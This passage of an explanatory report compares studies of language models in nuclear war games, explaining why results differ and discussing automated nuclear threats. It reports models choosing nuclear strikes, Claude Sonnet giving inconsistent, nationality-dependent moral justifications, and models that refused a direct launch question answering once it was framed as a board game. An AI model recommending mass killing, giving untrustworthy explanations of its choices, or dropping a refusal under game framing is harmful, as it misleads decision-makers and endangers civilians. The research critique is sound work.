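GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in nearly every run for Touchent, in most of its games for Payne and in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers for Jensen and colleagues. The model was the same, so most of the difference must come from the tests:

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per run | About 31, by two models | One | One |
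| What the model is trying to do | Win a contest for territory | Recommend a course of action | Win |
| Can the enemy retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Yes | Depends on the scenario | No |
| Choices | 30 | 5 | 11 |

Repeated play explains a good deal of why nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. If each of 31 decisions had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. At 10 per cent, about 96 per cent of games would. Payne's counts imply a rate in this range. They include 28 actions at the tactical level or above that had a turn after them, and the last turns of 21 games could add at most 42 more, for a maximum of 70 out of about 650 decisions, or 11 per cent. The same behaviour could therefore be described as nuclear use in about a tenth of decisions, which makes the models sound much less aggressive.

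The goal an AI player is given probably matters as well. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a war game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson suspect that the objective causes the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players make any move instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson admit they can't tell which difference mattered.

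Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a rival explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They think the models' training data contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about how to calm a crisis. This could help explain why nuclear threats are so common in all these tests, but not why the same model behaves so differently from one test to another.

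The options offered also affect what models choose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their escalation questions, models picked it 19 per cent of the time, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Touchent's scenario did not allow a negotiated settlement, and launching was always the best move under the rules. Models that launched were therefore following the prompt, and it is more surprising that some declined.

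### Newer models and real decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of their models in these three studies, and GLM and Qwen have newer versions. Tests of the current generation are scarce and informal. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) tested recent versions of Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi in November. In a game whose scoring always favoured a nuclear strike, Mistral's model destroyed its opponent even during a calm stand-off with no threat.

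In Fitoussi's most useful experiment, which wasn't about nuclear weapons, a model had to decide whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its country's civilians. The strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It justified striking China as proportionate, but when it played China, it declined to strike the United States, saying the strike would deliberately kill civilians. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5. Sonnet's inconsistency is a reason to distrust models' explanations of their choices, including the moral ones in Touchent's study and the strategic ones in Payne's.

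The models in these experiments faced invented crises, usually without the documents, tools and instructions that a defence ministry would give them, and no official had to decide whether to take their advice. Several of Touchent's models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, and answered only when the question was presented as a move in a board game. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues put the same questions to people, so their results can't show whether models are more willing than human advisers to use nuclear weapons. The surveys of Americans give some reason to doubt that they are, since large minorities, and sometimes majorities, chose a nuclear strike when the story made it look effective.

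Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game using language models should inform policy until someone has made an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. Until then, Matlin would use such games only to expose the models' failures. This limit is sensible because the studies are good evidence that a model's advice on nuclear use can change with the deadline, the language or the country, or from one run to the next, which makes relying on a single answer reckless.

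### Automated threats

The promises of human control have a drawback, because a government might make its nuclear threats more believable by giving up some control. The enemy knows that a leader can always back down from a threat to retaliate, which a machine that launches automatically after an attack can't do. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in *Out of the loop again* with survey experiments on British members of Parliament and the British public. They found that automated nuclear threats can be more credible than threats that leave the decision to people, because they reduce human control.

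The idea extends Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". It also offers a way around Kavka's paradox, because a leader who couldn't sincerely intend to retaliate would only have to switch the machine on beforehand. But whoever switched it on would be responsible for the people it killed if deterrence failed.

An automatic system can also launch on a false alarm. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of an enemy attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but had a 1 per cent yearly chance of launching by mistake. The yearly chance of nuclear war would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. Surveys can measure how believable people find such a threat, but not how often the system would launch by mistake.

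The system would also have to be public to deter anyone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the Soviet "dead hand" as a fast, automated system for launching nuclear weapons, though by most accounts officers in a bunker had to take the final step. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so it can't have done much to deter the United States. North Korea, by contrast, has published a law that provides for an automatic strike.
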